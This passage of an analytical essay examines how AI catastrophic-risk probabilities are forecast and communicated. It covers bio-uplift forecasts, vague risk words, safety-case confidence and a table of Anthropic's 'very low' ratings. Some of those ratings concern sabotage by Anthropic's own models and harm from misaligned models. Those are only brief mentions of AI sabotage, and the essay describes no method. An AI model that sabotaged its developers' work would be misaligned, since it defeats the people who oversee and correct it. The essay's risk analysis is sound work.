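In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the result of a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI models and 12% of those with only the internet would complete all three main tasks. In fact, 5.2% and 6.6% did, or about four people and five. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, and it used models from summer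 2025.

Forecasters therefore underestimated AI's performance on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. This casts doubt on the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, which depended on the written test, because a high score there may be weaker evidence of danger than the experts assumed.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a major outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, those two figures mean 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Quoting 0.3% alone would hide this 200-fold difference.

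After the respondents learned the trial's result and saw one another's forecasts, they moved closer together and the median fell to 0.2%. The result may have persuaded them, or they may have followed the group. The earlier 0.3% is also puzzling. The first study's experts had said the risk would be about 1.5% if an AI matched the virologists, and o3 had already done so when the respondents gave the 0.3% figure. The two studies surveyed different groups and defined the disaster slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, people may not raise their estimates as much as they say they will, which is a problem for anyone who bases a threshold on such forecasts.

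### Events nobody has listed

Forecasters can only give a probability to an event that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main limit on analysing catastrophic risks from AI. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who look only at the past count only the first group, and better estimates for the first two still leave out the third.

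Suppose a company lists nine ways its model could cause a catastrophe and correctly calculates that their combined probability is 1 in 1,000 a year. If a tenth way, which nobody has thought of, has a probability of 1 in 200, the true total is about six times the company's figure. The company won't discover the error by studying the nine more carefully. Nuclear analysts had the same problem before a French team found how dangerous a reactor could be at low power.

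Carpenter and colleagues propose a systematic way to lengthen the list. One group writes detailed stories of possible disasters, a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers receive a summary. The groups then repeat the process. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

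This should help, because people can at least assign a probability and a safeguard to a disaster on the list. But the underwriters have no records of such events, so their figures will be judgements too, and the process can't show how many disasters are still missing from the list.

Detailed stories can also mislead the people who estimate their probability. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent, which may help, though an underwriter can still find a good story too convincing. They hope the process will also calm exaggerated fears, because someone has to estimate how likely each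 frightening story is.

### What readers take words to mean

Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, argues that people can't govern AI by calculated risk because it changes too fast and depends too much on where they use it. He prefers qualitative judgements reached through public discussion, and warns against the "false certainty of quantification". He adds that how people measure risk affects which harms count and which experts get a hearing. For example, someone who worries about injustice may have little to contribute to a calculation of yearly damage in dollars.

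That is a good reason to discuss more than the number, but a weaker reason to replace a probability with a word, because people can mean very different things by the same word. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

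American intelligence agencies now use a scale that ties words to ranges of probability, with a lowest band of 1% to 5%. The scale may be fine for predicting an election, but it is far too coarse for epidemics, since 1.5% and 4% would get the same word and 0.3% would not be on the scale.

The best evidence that exact numbers contain real information is a 2018 study by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They rounded 888,328 forecasts of political events to the broad categories that common words express, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. If the difference between, say, 62% and 70% had been meaningless, rounding would have done no harm on average.

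This is strong evidence against the view that numerical forecasts of complicated events are always false precision. But it comes from questions whose answers people soon learned, and it can't be extended very far towards rare catastrophes. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). If the right probability is p, saying q instead raises the average penalty by (p − q)². Rounding 60% to 50% therefore adds 0.01 to the average penalty. Rounding 0.1% up to 1% adds only about 0.00008, even though it multiplies the expected deaths by ten. Even a very large collection of ordinary forecasts might not show whether anyone can tell 0.1% from 1%.

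If a writer's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, replacing the number with a vague word doesn't reduce the error, and it also leaves readers unsure what the writer meant.

### "Very low" at Anthropic

Anthropic's ratings of its own models show what words can and can't do.

| When | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
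| February 2026 | Sabotage by its models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Automated research | "Very low" |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | New types of such weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
| April 2026 | Overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
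| August 2026 | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models | "low rather than very low" |

A reader of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) can tell from these phrases that the company was more worried about new types of weapons than about automated research. It's harder to tell how much more worried. In April, Anthropic decided that the risk had gone up but still called it "very low", so readers could see the increase only because the company added a clause about it. If "very low" covers everything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the risk could grow a thousandfold and still be called "very low".

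The August change is also hard to interpret because readers can't tell how large it was. Anthropic attributed it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, which is a legitimate reason to raise an estimate. Suppose a company is 90% sure that a risk is 1 in 10,000 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood its model and the risk is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then about 1 in 900 (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01), eleven times the first figure. Anthropic's estimate may have risen elevenfold, as in this example, or by only 50%.

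Outside reviewers have to work with the same vague words. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR could have meant 1 in 100,000 and Anthropic 1 in 500, and they might not have noticed the difference. For automated research, "very low" rested partly on the staff survey that METR criticized, in which "unlikely" could mean anything below 50%.

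Outsiders also can't easily tell how a rating should change when one of the facts behind it does. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against known types of weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters had a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably much less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the February rating may still have been right. But if Anthropic had published its estimates of how many people might attempt an attack and how many the filters would stop, outsiders could have redone the calculation.

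Anthropic (2025) said it published no figure for sabotage because its staff didn't understand the possible routes to a catastrophe well enough to reach "a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". This is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but a company can be more informative than "very low" without a consensus or a precise estimate. It could ask twenty staff members each for a probability and publish the spread. If half said less than 1 in 10,000 and three said more than 1 in 100, readers would learn a lot, including that the company hadn't resolved the question.

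### Ways to show the uncertainty

The simplest way to show the uncertainty in a risk score is to give a range. In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, giving a numerical range reduced people's trust only slightly, while describing the uncertainty in words tended to reduce it more. This suggests that companies would lose less public trust by admitting uncertainty than they may fear. However, the experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, and people might respond differently to a probability of mass death.

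A more serious problem is that experts often make their ranges too narrow, as the analysts of reactors and other technical systems did. To reduce this, SaferAI's method asks experts how confident they are in their own limits, but its results were still uneven. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range, yet the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

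A range doesn't show where a number came from. In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed that a number used in policy should also have a "pedigree", a grade for the quality of the work behind it. Graders might give separate marks from 0 to 4 for the theory, the data and how widely other experts accept the result. In the example of the five steps, the 0.3 for getting past the safeguards might come from thousands of tests, while the 0.1 for obtaining materials might come from one person's guess. Multiplying them hides this difference, but their pedigrees would show the company which one to study next. The grades depend on judgement too, so graders could disagree, as security experts do when they score software flaws.

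Forecasters can also earn trust by predicting things that people can check soon. The laboratory trial worked well for this because everyone stated a number before the result was known, and most learned they had been wrong. It was less useful for choosing between estimates of the larger danger, an outbreak. The fifteen most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, but their upper quartile was still more than 70 times their lower quartile.

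Some researchers want to quantify confidence in a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough, by assigning a probability to each claim and combining these into a probability for the conclusion. Murray and colleagues note that this demands extremely high confidence in every claim, and that simple ways of combining the probabilities often assume the claims are independent. If an argument needs 20 claims to be true and each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has an 82% chance when the claims are independent (0.99²⁰), but a 99% chance when they could only be false together, because of the same mistake.

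Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in 2017. They found that proponents usually support these methods with an example that gives a plausible answer, and seldom with an experiment or a study of past cases. They then constructed counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible answers, and concluded that nobody should rely on the methods to approve a critical system without further validation.

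Suppose a safety case covers 20 dangers, and reviewers are 99% confident that the company has dealt with 19 of them but only 10% confident about the last. A method that averages these figures gives about 95%, which sounds reassuring even though the company has probably failed to control one of the dangers. Publishing the lowest figure next to the average would prevent that mistake with almost no extra work.
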